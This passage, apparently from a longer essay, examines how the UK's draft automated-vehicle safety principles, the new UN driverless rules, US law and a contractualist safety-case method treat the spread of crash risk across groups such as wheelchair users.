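The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads in Great Britain safer with these vehicles than without them. The latest draft is in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation published in June.

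The British government preferred the standard "careful and competent" to "safer than the average driver" because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Waymo's comparisons with average drivers, which the consultation cites, therefore don't show that its cars would meet that standard.

Under Principle 6, vehicles should improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". They should also interact safely with everyone under Principle 7, which lists children, older adults and disabled people among those at greater risk. No other rule in the table comes as close to Koopman's proposed limit on risk transfer.

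The wording of principle 6 is vague, however. "Disproportionate" permits some increase in risk, although elsewhere the consultation says that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. The draft doesn't define "group". Like Koopman's limit, it also doesn't specify whether an increase is measured against human drivers or earlier software, and that choice would determine whether the hypothetical update that hurt group B is allowed.

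The government decided against a numerical target because too few automated vehicles will be on British roads in the next few years to show whether they meet one. Crash counts for a small group would take far longer to become informative. The draft instead describes behavior that an examiner can check before approving a vehicle. This approach could work well for wheelchair users if the tests include them, since one badly handled encounter on a track reveals a problem without billions of miles of driving.

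RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers could mask important differences in drivers' experience, impairment and driving conditions. The warning applies equally to differences among people outside the car.

The consultation was due to close on September 9, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), which represents British insurance brokers. The law will then require the transport secretary only to have "particular regard" to the principles when judging whether a vehicle is safe, which is weaker than requiring the vehicle to satisfy every one.

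### The new UN rules and US law

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must have a safety management system and make a safety case that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The general standard, as quoted in the British consultation, is that the vehicles must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring vehicles after release. None of these descriptions mentions a separate limit on the risk to any group, so a manufacturer could probably rely on averages unless an approval authority asked for more.

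The rules come in two versions, under different international agreements. The version for countries that approve vehicles before sale is not yet law. In a notice, the United Nations (2026) said it received the draft on July 28 and would allow six months for objections, so the regulation can't take effect before early 2027.

The United States hasn't joined that agreement, though a UN official quoted in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) lists the country among the markets that have endorsed the rules. The United States has joined the parallel agreement, but under it a country that votes for a rule only has to consider adopting it.

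There still appears to be no federal test of how well automated vehicles protect different groups of pedestrians. FMVSS 127 will require cars to brake for two standard dummies, neither of which represents someone with a mobility aid. Defect law is broader, because NHTSA can require a recall when a defect poses an unreasonable risk, even if the vehicle's overall safety record is good. Waymo's cars injured far fewer pedestrians than average drivers would have, yet the company filed a recall over how they behaved around stopped school buses. But this protection usually starts only after someone has noticed a pattern, which is difficult when crash reports don't record who uses a wheelchair.

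### A safety case for fair shares of risk

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, propose extending the safety case to require developers to argue that people share the benefits and residual risks equitably. By their contractualist standard, deploying a system is acceptable if nobody affected by it could reasonably reject the decision.

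An imaginary robotaxi service illustrates the method. The developer lists the groups the service affects, from passengers and pedestrians to the city council, and records how each could benefit, with evidence of how likely and how important each benefit is. The developer does the same for hazards and for limits on people's freedom, then enters the hazards that remain after safety work in a residual-risk matrix, a table showing who bears which risk.

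The developer then compares the benefits and risks for each group. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for little benefit must receive more benefits or compensation. The service must also not entrench existing inequalities, as it might if disabled passengers couldn't use it. Finally, experts and representatives of the people affected propose changes until everyone can endorse the result. If the developer can't eliminate an unacceptable combination of benefits and risks, it should not deploy the system.

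These requirements rule out averaging risk over everyone, but an average over a badly chosen group might still meet them. In the robotaxi example, pedestrians share a group with local residents and human taxi drivers. Porter and colleagues list biased training data as a hazard, but the group's average would still hide Adam's risk unless someone gave people like him a separate row. They also set no numerical limit on physical risk, and a company that writes its own argument has an incentive to find other people's objections unreasonable. This is partly why they want affected people to take part. They also warn against letting the richest and most powerful parties dominate.

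A separate row for wheelchair users would be mostly blank today because carmakers don't publish the miss rates needed to fill it. But an official applying Britain's principle 6, or reviewing a safety case under the UN rules, could treat the missing figures as a reason to withhold approval until the developer had tested the system with wheelchair users.
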